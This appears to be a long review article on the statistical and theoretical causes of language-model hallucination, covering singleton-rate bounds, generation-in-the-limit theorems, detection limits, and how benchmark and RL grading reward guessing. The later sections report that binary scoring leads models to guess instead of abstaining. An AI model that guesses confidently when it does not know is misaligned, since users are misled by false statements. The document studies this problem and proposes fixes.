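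They combine Turing's estimate with the is-it-valid theorem in a model of arbitrary facts. Every question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of options and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training data consists of N examples, each of which gives either the correct answer to a question or "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by N. Then for any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%:

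**error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The proof relies mainly on questions that the training data never answers. Their correct answers cannot have influenced the model, so they can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. Suppose the trained model accepts 100 of a stranger's 365 possible birthdays as valid. The chance that it rejects the right one is 265/365, and on average it accepts 100/365 of the wrong ones. These add up to 1 however many dates it accepts, so on these questions the model classifies no better than a coin toss, with a misclassification rate of one half. The is-it-valid theorem doubles this to 1, so the result is the whole probability of meeting an unanswered question, which Turing's method estimates by the singleton rate.

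With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and a perfectly calibrated model, the term 2/|E| is about 0.5 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.4, so the next term is about 145.5 divided by 10,000, or 1.5 points. The model must therefore answer at least 18.0% of the questions falsely. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 7.7% with a million examples and no positive minimum with 10,000, so the theorem is only useful for large collections of facts.

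Kalai and colleagues show that no one could prove a much higher minimum, by describing a calibrated algorithm whose error rate comes close to the bound. The algorithm memorises every answer in the data. When a question is new, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an option at random. With the numbers above, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

This algorithm also shows why letting a model say "I don't know" doesn't remove the bound. A calibrated model abstains only about as often as people did in its training text. People rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday, or start a sentence about someone's lunch and then admit that they don't know what it was, so a model that imitates their writing will rarely do so either.

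The 18% figure also rests on the assumption that people ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data, where Einstein's birthday comes up far more often than a stranger's. The error rate will be lower if users mostly ask about celebrities and higher if they mostly ask about their neighbours.

### Tests with made-up corpora

Counting every fact in a commercial model's training text would be very hard, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built their own training data. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for *PNAS*.) The data consisted of lists from the film database IMDb, each with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns repeated some lists more than others to vary the share of facts that appeared only once from 0% to 100%. They began with bigram models, which choose each item by looking only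 at the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 lists and then generated 10,000 more, and a generated list counted as a hallucination if it wasn't one of the true lists.

As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. At the top of this range, the bound would require a rate of 100% from perfectly calibrated models. It required less of these models because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased with the share of one-off facts.

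A bigram model is an imperfect test of the theory because it picks a film's year from the genre alone. It can therefore combine parts of two true lists into a false one, even if both appeared many times in its training data. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory hallucinated less but showed the same relationship.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately made the models less calibrated while keeping the share of one-off facts fixed. They counted the word pairs in a random selection of training examples an extra time. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 examples, or about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, and the effect was strongest where one-off facts were common. They think it works because the model becomes overconfident about the repeated facts and so assigns less probability to uncertain statements, many of which are false. Repeating all the examples had no effect because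 it leaves every probability unchanged.

Next they fine-tuned four small transformers on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, hallucination was lower when fewer of the biographies were one-offs. The results of repeating examples were more mixed:

- In T5-Small, with one-offs making up about 28% of the data, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%.
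- In two versions of GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucination. Repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%.
- Repetition at both stages made no difference to any of the models.

The repetition that led to the improvement in T5-Small also stalled its progress at completing prompts such as a person's name followed by "birthday is". Without the repetition, the model kept getting slightly better at this task. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may produce the repeated facts too often.

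The GPT-2 result is a reminder that the theorem gives only a minimum rate of false statements. More miscalibration lowers that minimum, but the model's actual rate need not fall. For example, a model could know 800 of the 1,000 birthdays and state confidently that everyone else was born on 1 January. Its δ would be about 20%, so the theorem would not require it to make any false statements, yet about 20% of its statements would be false. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in the same bigram set-up. Differentially private training protects the people in the data by limiting how much a model can learn from any single example. It made the models less calibrated, and they hallucinated more.

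These experiments support the link between one-off facts and hallucination in small models and artificial data. They don't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, where facts overlap and the same fact appears in many wordings.

### Which errors the bound explains

The singleton-rate theorem applies to facts that nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala contrast these with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523. A model can learn the rule behind this inequality even if it has never seen the inequality itself. There is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, which fits the observation that large models rarely make spelling mistakes.

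The theorem doesn't explain the invented articles and books that chatbots became notorious for citing. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a paper nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes, so few references should appear only once in the training data. They suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. If so, a larger model or a database of publications could solve the problem, but neither would help with a fact that nobody recorded.

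The is-it-valid theorem is broader because it applies whatever the reason for the misclassification. One reason is that the model is unsuited to the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Its prediction depends only on the words "out of" in both cases, so it must be wrong at least half the time. No amount of data would fix this, but a model that uses more of the preceding words can complete both sentences correctly.

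Kalai and colleagues put a more recent mistake in the same category. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. So a better model can avoid some of the errors that follow from the general theorem, but it still cannot work out a stranger's birthday.

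More training data may not make one-off facts rare. A fact that appears once in a small corpus may well appear ten times in a larger one, but the larger corpus also contains new rare facts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) suggests that if ideas in text are as unevenly distributed as words are, some will always appear only once in the training data, however large it is.

How fast the singleton rate falls depends on how uneven the distribution is. Suppose the frequency of the *i*-th most common fact is proportional to 1/*i*<sup>1.1</sup>. Then ten times as much text lowers the singleton rate by only about a fifth. If the exponent is 1.5, the same increase lowers it by more than half. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training data, which can turn a fact that appeared several times into one that appears once. Miao and Kearns think their results are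 a reason to be less strict about removing duplicates.

### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model can't avoid hallucinating just by being uncalibrated, even though the bound applies only to calibrated models. They define innovation as giving some probability to statements that are not in the training data. In Kalai and Vempala's original framework, any model that does this will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, because the framework assumes that everything in the training data is true.

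The result depends on the original framework's assumption that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, almost any new statement the model produces will be false. A larger corpus doesn't change this, because Das and Srivastava's bounds depend on how much the model innovates and do not weaken as the corpus grows. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound, under the same assumptions, does weaken, which had left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination.

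A model can therefore avoid errors by repeating only what it has read, including the sentence "I don't know". But the framework defines a fact as any statement that the source might contain, whether or not it is true. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never include counts as a hallucination.

Treating all unseen statements alike is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for chemistry. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could almost never discover anything under this assumption. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, a model that states them makes one error per discovery on average, but if the chance is 10%, it makes nine.

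Discoveries, like hallucinations, come from the part of the source that the training data missed, so Uzunoglu and colleagues use the same share of one-off facts to bound the rate of discoveries. For example, if this share is 20% and no frontier statement has more than a 50% chance of being true, at most about 10% of a calibrated model's statements can be discoveries.

They tested this by training models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result too recent for the model to have seen. Models whose training data had more one-off facts made more discoveries, and the relationship was weaker when repeated training had made the models less calibrated. This is some reason not to treat one-off facts purely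 as a nuisance, at least in science. Scientists can test a model's proposals before relying on them, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday usually has no such check.

### Are hallucinations inevitable?

People who worked on these theorems have given seemingly opposite answers about whether hallucinations are inevitable. In OpenAI's September 2025 summary, Kalai and colleagues say they are not, because models can abstain. Vempala, who contributed to that summary, says in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (November 2026) that they are inevitable "because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset".

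Vempala's explanation includes the theorem's main condition, that the model is calibrated to its training data. He adds that until a model has seen all the world's information, and all of it is correct, it may have to guess some answers, which could lead to hallucinations. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement, because a model only has to guess if it has to answer. However, a reader who saw only Vempala's first sentence would probably think it applied to every chatbot.

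The 2025 preprint is more precise, but its heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models" is still a little too broad. The theorem applies to base models that are well calibrated, on subjects where the training text contains many arbitrary facts that appear only once. Pretraining makes good calibration likely, but only some subjects have many such facts.

Kalai and colleagues also conclude that if a chatbot makes no errors, it must be poorly calibrated in the theorem's sense. A model that answers correctly for 800 of the 1,000 birthdays and abstains on the rest has a δ of about 20%, because its source almost never abstains. Most people would want an honest assistant to abstain in these cases, and doing so is a fault only if the aim is to imitate the source.

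Such a model can still be calibrated the way weather forecasts are, with its confidence matching how often it is right. A developer can therefore give up the kind of calibration that forces errors and still have a model whose confidence is informative. Post-training is the natural place to do this, and Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess in large part because grading gives no credit for abstaining.

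## Can a model avoid falsehood without saying less?

A model that abstains on every birthday it hasn't learned avoids errors by answering fewer questions. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) use a game to study whether a model could avoid errors without saying less. An adversary picks a set of strings, called a language, from a list of candidates that the generator can also consult. The adversary then reveals the strings in this set one at a time, in any order, until each has eventually appeared. After each one, the generator must output a string it hasn't seen yet. It succeeds if, from some point onwards, everything it outputs belongs to the chosen set.

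Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat each set as a possible world and its members as the statements that are true in that world. The generator receives only true statements and must keep producing new ones. It cannot abstain, and it gets no feedback on whether its output is true. The list of worlds can be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

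Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one generator succeeds for every countable list. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for calibrated models, because their generator isn't designed to match how often statements occur in its examples.

### A generator that plays safe

Suppose someone numbers all the statements on a subject, and the possible worlds are:

- **World 1:** every statement is true.
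- **World 2:** statements 1 and 2 are true, and so is every multiple of 2.
- **World 3:** statements 1 to 3 are true, and so is every multiple of 4.
- **World 4:** statements 1 to 4 are true, and so is every multiple of 8.

The list continues in the same way, so in World 5 the true statements are 1 to 5 and the multiples of 16.

A generator that believes in the first world on the list until a revealed statement contradicts it will fail if the truth is World 5. True examples can rule out a world only if it is missing one of them, so they never rule out a world that is too large, meaning one that contains every true statement plus some false ones. Everything true in World 5 is also true in World 1, so the adversary never reveals anything that contradicts World 1, and the generator keeps stating falsehoods such as 6 and 7 forever.

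Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator uses a more cautious rule. At step *t*, it takes the first *t* worlds on the list and discards any that are missing at least one of the statements revealed so far. It then keeps each remaining world that is contained in every remaining world before it on the list. The worlds it keeps are nested, and it picks a new statement from the innermost one.

To see why this works, suppose the truth is seventh on the list. When the adversary reveals a true statement that an earlier world lacks, the generator discards that world. Eventually every earlier world that remains contains the whole truth, so the truth becomes one of the nested worlds. The innermost world is then either the truth or a part of it, so everything the generator says is true.

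But the generator can't detect when it has reached this point, so it has to stay cautious. The table shows what happens if the truth is World 1 and the adversary counts upwards.

| Step | Revealed so far | Innermost world | Generator's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | World 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | World 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | World 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 to 10 | World 10 | 512 |
| 20 | 1 to 20 | World 20 | 524,288 |

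At step 20, World 1 and World 20 both fit the evidence, and 524,288 is the lowest new number that is true in both. The generator never states a falsehood, but it states only 19 of the first million truths, and its choices keep getting sparser. Researchers call this kind of narrowing mode collapse, a term from work on image generators that produced only a few kinds of picture. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025) point out that a program that prints "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English.

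### Saying everything that is true

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, ask whether a generator that avoids falsehoods can also have breadth, meaning that it eventually becomes able to output every true statement it hasn't seen. They show that this is often impossible. The answer depends on a problem E. Mark Gold posed in 1967, in which a learner has to name the correct world. A list of possible worlds is identifiable if some learner always settles on the correct one eventually. They prove that if a list isn't identifiable, no generator can combine breadth with truth, provided a program can decide whether a given string is one of the generator's possible outputs. This includes generators that write one word or word fragment at a time, as language models do. When a list is identifiable, a generator can have both breadth and truth.

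Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, give an elementary proof that works for every generator, but only for particular lists. Their method also works for the worlds above. The adversary starts as if the truth were World 5, revealing 1 to 5, 16, 32, 48 and so on. A generator that eventually stops making false statements must eventually become unable to output anything outside World 5. Suppose this happens just after the adversary reveals 48. The adversary then reveals every number below 48 that it skipped and continues as if the truth were World 48, until the generator is also unable to output anything outside World 48.

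The adversary repeats this forever and reveals every number, so World 1 is the true world. Yet the generator has repeatedly limited itself to a smaller world that leaves out almost all of them. It can avoid this only by remaining able to state falsehoods in the case where one of the smaller worlds is true.

The trade-off can be much milder if a few mistakes are acceptable. In another of Charikar and Pabbaraju's examples, either all the integers are true or all but one are. This list of worlds isn't identifiable, because however many integers the adversary has revealed, a false one could be among the rest. But a generator can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, which includes every true statement and at most one false one. When the list of worlds is finite, there is no trade-off, because every finite list is identifiable.

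Kalavasis and colleagues define truth and breadth by what a model could output, however improbable. By this standard, a language model that gives every string some positive probability already has complete breadth and already hallucinates. The theorem therefore supports an existence claim and gives no error rate.

### Covering half of the truth

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, ask the generator to output a fraction of the true statements instead of all of them. They put the true statements in a fixed order and calculate what fraction of the first *N* the generator ever outputs. The lower density is the limit inferior of this fraction as *N* grows, which is roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning. It is zero for the generator in the table above. Kleinberg and Wei construct a different generator that eventually stops making false statements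 and has a lower density of at least 1/8, for any countable list and whatever the adversary does.

Their generator regularly goes back from narrow worlds to broader ones. A simplified version here would state the lowest unused number whenever a new example rules out its current narrow world. If the truth is World 1 and the adversary counts upwards, this happens at every step from the fifth onwards, so the generator covers the numbers in order. If the truth is World 5, the generator makes a few false statements, but these stop once World 5 is its narrow world, because no true example can rule it out. An adversary could defeat this simple rule by rarely revealing the examples that trigger it, and much of the real proof deals with such strategies.

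Kleinberg and Wei (2026) report in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that later work raised the guarantee from 1/8 to 1/2. No generator can guarantee more, even if it knows which world is true, because the adversary can always reveal the lowest-numbered truth that neither side has used. The adversary then reaches about half of the truths before the generator does.

This is a large improvement on zero, but it counts everything the generator outputs over an endless series of updates, while a chatbot's users talk to one version at a time. Kleinberg and Wei show that, for some lists, any generator that works from one world at a time, and eventually only from worlds inside the truth, must keep returning to worlds that contain almost none of the truth. A developer who stopped training at one of those points would release a very narrow model.

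A generator can also cover half of the truth overall while neglecting a whole subject. If the statements are in order of date, for example, it might produce almost no statements about one century. Kleinberg and Wei therefore study a stricter measure, which requires good coverage of every sufficiently long stretch of statements. For some countable lists, the best guarantee on this measure is zero. If the statements are arranged by two or more features, such as date and place, a generator that does as well as possible in one world may have to do worse in another.

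### Allowing a fixed rate of falsehoods

In the results so far, the generator has had to stop making false statements altogether. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, July 2026) allows it to keep making them forever at a limited rate. The hallucination rate is the long-run share of steps at which the generator says something false. A generator that erred only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make infinitely many errors but have a hallucination rate of zero.

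They find a strict hierarchy. For every rate above zero, up to and including 100%, there is a collection of worlds for which a generator can achieve that rate but no lower one. For instance, some collection allows a rate of 30% but not 29%. There are also collections for which the achievable density has a ceiling, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, and allowing more false statements does nothing to raise it. (A generator could lower its rate by repeating a few truths that the adversary hasn't revealed yet, so Panigrahi and colleagues prove a version of the hierarchy that forbids repetition.)

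All these collections are uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list could not include every world in them. They have to be, because a generator can always stop making errors altogether when the collection is countable.

Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for some collections of possible worlds, an adversary can prevent any generator from making even one true statement. An example with birthdays shows how this can happen when the collection is uncountable. Suppose there are infinitely many strangers, and every way of assigning birthdays to them is a possible world. The adversary has to choose the world in advance, but it can work out what the generator will guess. For each stranger, it can therefore choose a date that the generator won't have guessed before the date is revealed, and reveal it before the generator runs out of dates to try. Every guess is then false.

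By contrast, the worlds that computer programs can describe are countable, because the programs themselves can be listed. If a program determined everyone's birthday, a generator could eventually state new birthdays correctly, but that isn't realistic for real birthdays. The singleton rate is a better guide to errors about them than either of these results, because it comes from actual data and doesn't assume an adversary.

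### Why false examples help

Perhaps a separate program could catch the falsehoods instead. In Karbasi and colleagues' version of the game, a detector receives true statements one by one and may check whether a particular model could output any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model can output anything false.

They prove that a detector can always do this if and only if the list of worlds is identifiable. If a learner can name the true world, the detector can compare the model's outputs with it. Conversely, if a detector works, a learner can run it on each world on the list as if that world were a model. The detector eventually rules out every world that contains a falsehood, and the revealed examples rule out every world that lacks a truth. The first world on the list that passes both tests is the true one.

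The adversary from the section on breadth also defeats detectors. A model that can output every numbered statement hallucinates in every world except World 1. The adversary reveals numbers from World 5 until the detector reports a hallucination, then fills in the numbers it skipped and repeats the process with a later world. It eventually reveals every number, which makes World 1 the true world. The detector therefore reports a hallucination infinitely often, even though the model outputs nothing false.

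Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their impossibility result with a list in which world *i* consists of the multiples of *i*. The example is mistaken. This list is identifiable, because the greatest common divisor of the revealed numbers eventually equals *i*. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.

Detection becomes possible for every countable list if the adversary must go through every possible statement, true and false, and label each one correctly. The detector then only has to check whether the model could output any of the statements labelled false. Any false statement the model could output eventually turns up with its label, and a model that can't output one never triggers an alarm.

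Labels also help generators. The simple strategy of believing in the first world until something contradicts it now succeeds, because a false statement can show that a world is too large. If the truth is World 5, the label "false" on statement 6 eliminates World 1. Every incorrect world disagrees with the truth about some statement, so the generator eventually reaches the correct world and can say everything true in it. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that with both true and false examples, truth and breadth are compatible for every countable list.

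Both groups present this as a theoretical argument for human feedback. Pretraining text has no labels, whereas a person who marks an answer as wrong provides information that true examples lack. But the argument supports correct labels from any source, including a calculator or a proof checker. It also assumes that the labels are correct and eventually cover every statement. RLHF preferences don't guarantee this, because people may prefer a false reply.

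### How long "eventually" can be

None of the guarantees for infinite lists limits how many examples the generator needs. Kalavasis and colleagues show that when examples are drawn at random, the probability that a generator is still able to say something false can fall exponentially as the number of examples grows. But the rate depends on the unknown source of the examples, so a developer couldn't use this result to decide when to stop training.

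For a finite list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some fixed number of examples is always enough, though that number can be enormous. If two worlds on the list share exactly a million true statements, and the adversary reveals those first, any new statement is false in at least one of the two worlds. The generator can't be sure of avoiding a falsehood when it makes a new statement until it has seen a million and one examples.

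Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Language Generation in the Limit*, study how many examples this can take. They consider context-free grammars, the kind of rules that define much of the syntax of programming languages. From any program, they build two grammars whose languages share exactly 2<sup>*t*</sup> strings if the program stops after *t* steps. A general method for calculating how many examples are enough would therefore solve the halting problem, so none exists. There is such a method for regular languages, a simpler class, but they construct four that require more than 2<sup>10,000</sup> examples.

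The guarantees also assume that all the examples are true. Mehrotra and colleagues find that a generator can still succeed for every countable list if the proportion of false examples shrinks towards zero, but not if it stays at, say, 1%. Infinitely many false examples, however rare, rule out a density guarantee that holds for every countable list, unless the adversary has to present the examples in roughly a standard order, such as from easy to hard. Missing examples do less damage, and *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) shows that if the adversary reveals only 60% of the truth, a generator can still cover at least 20%.

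In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) describe most results about generation in the limit as qualitative, and study a version that quantifies the data and time needed. Statements have a fixed length and examples arrive at random. With high probability, the model's output must be within a small distance ε of a uniform choice among all the true statements. Such a model says something false at most a fraction ε of the time and leaves out at most a fraction ε of the true statements. If a small amount of error is allowed, a model can therefore avoid nearly all falsehood while still covering nearly all the true statements, even without false examples.

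If computing time doesn't matter, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the possible worlds are. When it does matter, there are collections of worlds that no efficient algorithm can learn in this way, under a cryptographic assumption, even though some closely related tasks are easy. For strangers' birthdays, the VC dimension equals the number of strangers, and a model would have to see most of the birthdays before it could state most of them correctly.

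## Does grading models on accuracy reward guessing?

The generators in these games must always produce a new statement. A chatbot can abstain, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues call this binary grading and argue that it helps explain why chatbots still hallucinate after so much post-training meant to stop them.

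### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Under binary grading, an accepted answer scores one point, while a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero. Suppose a question has a finite list of possible answers, and the grader will accept at least one of them. A model that doesn't know which can still give each answer a probability of being accepted. These probabilities add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above zero. Giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, however little the model knows.

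A random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Asked about 10,000 strangers, a model that always guesses scores about 27 points more than one that always abstains, but it also makes about 9,973 false statements.

A penalty for errors changes the best policy. If an error costs L points and the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is *p* − L(1 − *p*). This is above zero only if

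***p* > L/(1 + L)**

Kalai and colleagues call this threshold *t*.

| Cost of an error (L) | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above (*t*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

Giving partial credit for abstaining can create the same incentives as penalizing errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention *t* and an error 0. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns these into 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*). So 75% credit for "I don't know" is equivalent to a 3-point penalty for errors on a test where a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention 0.

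Blind guessing at a birthday loses points on average if the penalty for a wrong answer is above 1/364 of a point. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the penalty has to be above 1/3. No single penalty is right for every question, because some errors do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

### A comparison of two models

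Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The net score in the table is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Unanswered | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 |

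On accuracy, o4-mini wins by 4.6 points, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini comes out ahead as soon as an error costs more than about 0.08 points. With a full point at stake, a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would beat both models, with a net score of zero. (OpenAI's own system card gives slightly different figures for the same test, with o4-mini ahead by 24% to 22% on accuracy and wrong 75% of the time against 26%.)

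The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. o4-mini's original lead in accuracy therefore came from being more willing to guess, not from knowing more.

The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's rate of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its error rate by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. Most users would probably prefer that the model abstain on those questions.

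### What the popular benchmarks reward

To see how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed four influential leaderboards in June 2025 and selected ten tests used in them. Nine of the ten used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option, and SWE-bench, where models try to fix software bugs and score zero whether they submit a broken fix or admit failure.

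The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, guessing may raise a model's score, because a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Humanity's Last Exam, another of the ten, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Measuring calibration error doesn't discourage false answers either, because a model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

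Ten tests are a small sample, and the review covers only headline leaderboards. HELM, the framework behind one of them, contains hundreds of tests, some of which count "I don't know" as a correct answer. Still, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) finds that MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, four older benchmarks that model developers have long reported, give no credit for abstaining.

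The incentive to guess is stronger on some tests than on others. A blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average on a four-option question, but almost nothing on a mathematics problem with a free-form answer. On free-form problems, binary grading mainly rewards a model for giving an uncertain answer that has some real chance of being right.

### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how errors and abstentions will be scored, which they call open rubrics. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

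The next table shows each result without and with this agreement check. (The error rates come from subtracting the reported net score from the accuracy, so rounding may shift them by a point.)

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Errors, no rule stated | Score, L = 0 stated | Score, L = 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
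| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the question didn't mention a scoring rule, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the rule, the check raised every model's score, including at the higher penalties of 3 and 9.

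At L = 0, the question includes an instruction never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The improvement there shows that a second attempt helps a little when wrong answers carry no penalty, not that a model can abstain more without losing accuracy.

An unstated penalty would also have favoured the check. For example, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 without any mention of the rule. The open rubric also gives cautious models a fair chance on the accuracy test itself. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% simply because the question told it to guess.

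Telling models about a penalty didn't make them cautious enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. They generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still answered many questions on which their chance of being right was below the threshold.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A test without a stated confidence rule is closer to ordinary use in this respect, and can show whether a model answers medical questions more carefully than trivia without being told to.

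### Do scores change the models?

The proof shows only which answer gets the best score, so it leaves open whether any model learned to guess because of a leaderboard. In OpenAI's summary of the research, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations", but that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess.

Ravikumar distinguishes three points where incentives can act: the reward during training, the choice of which model to release, and decisions about a particular product, such as a medical chatbot. Changing a benchmark mainly affects which model developers release. It affects training only if they also use the benchmark's questions as training data.

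There is little evidence on whether accuracy scores affect which models developers release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers often finish with several candidates of similar overall quality, and that a clear lead on an arena-style leaderboard can decide which one they choose. But these leaderboards rank models by users' votes, so this doesn't show that accuracy scores favour models that guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA. One test among dozens may not have much influence on a release, but the example shows that a developer can accept a lower accuracy score in return for fewer errors.

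The evidence about training is much better. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) reports that almost all successful uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning have rewarded correct answers with 1 and everything else with 0. Training uses these binary grades directly to update the model's parameters.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this reward with one that deducts a point for errors. They trained two small open-weight models on questions people typed into Google. For each question, the model wrote a group of replies, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

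Suppose one reply in a group of four is correct, one is wrong and two are abstentions. With binary rewards (1 for a correct reply, 0 for anything else), the average is 0.25, so training makes the correct reply more likely and the other three less likely, with the same penalty for each abstention as for the error. If no reply in the group is correct, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

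| Model and reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, errors cost 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, binary reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, errors cost 1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |

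The binary reward eliminated abstention in both models, as the argument predicts, but its effect on false answers differed. Llama rarely abstained before training, and training improved its accuracy enough to reduce its error rate. Qwen had abstained on nearly a third of the questions, and its error rate rose by 18.5 percentage points. So a reward for guessing can make false statements more common, but doesn't always do so.

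Gao and colleagues also trained both models to imitate correct answers, without scoring. This too reduced abstention to zero, and errors rose to 60.0% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen. Examples that always give a definite answer can evidently teach a model to guess as effectively as scoring can.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a similar effect in mathematics. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on problems that had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. In some cases, training cut the rate at which models declined to answer such problems by more than 80%. On one set of unanswerable word problems, three of the four trained models declined to answer 1% or fewer, and the fourth declined 8%.

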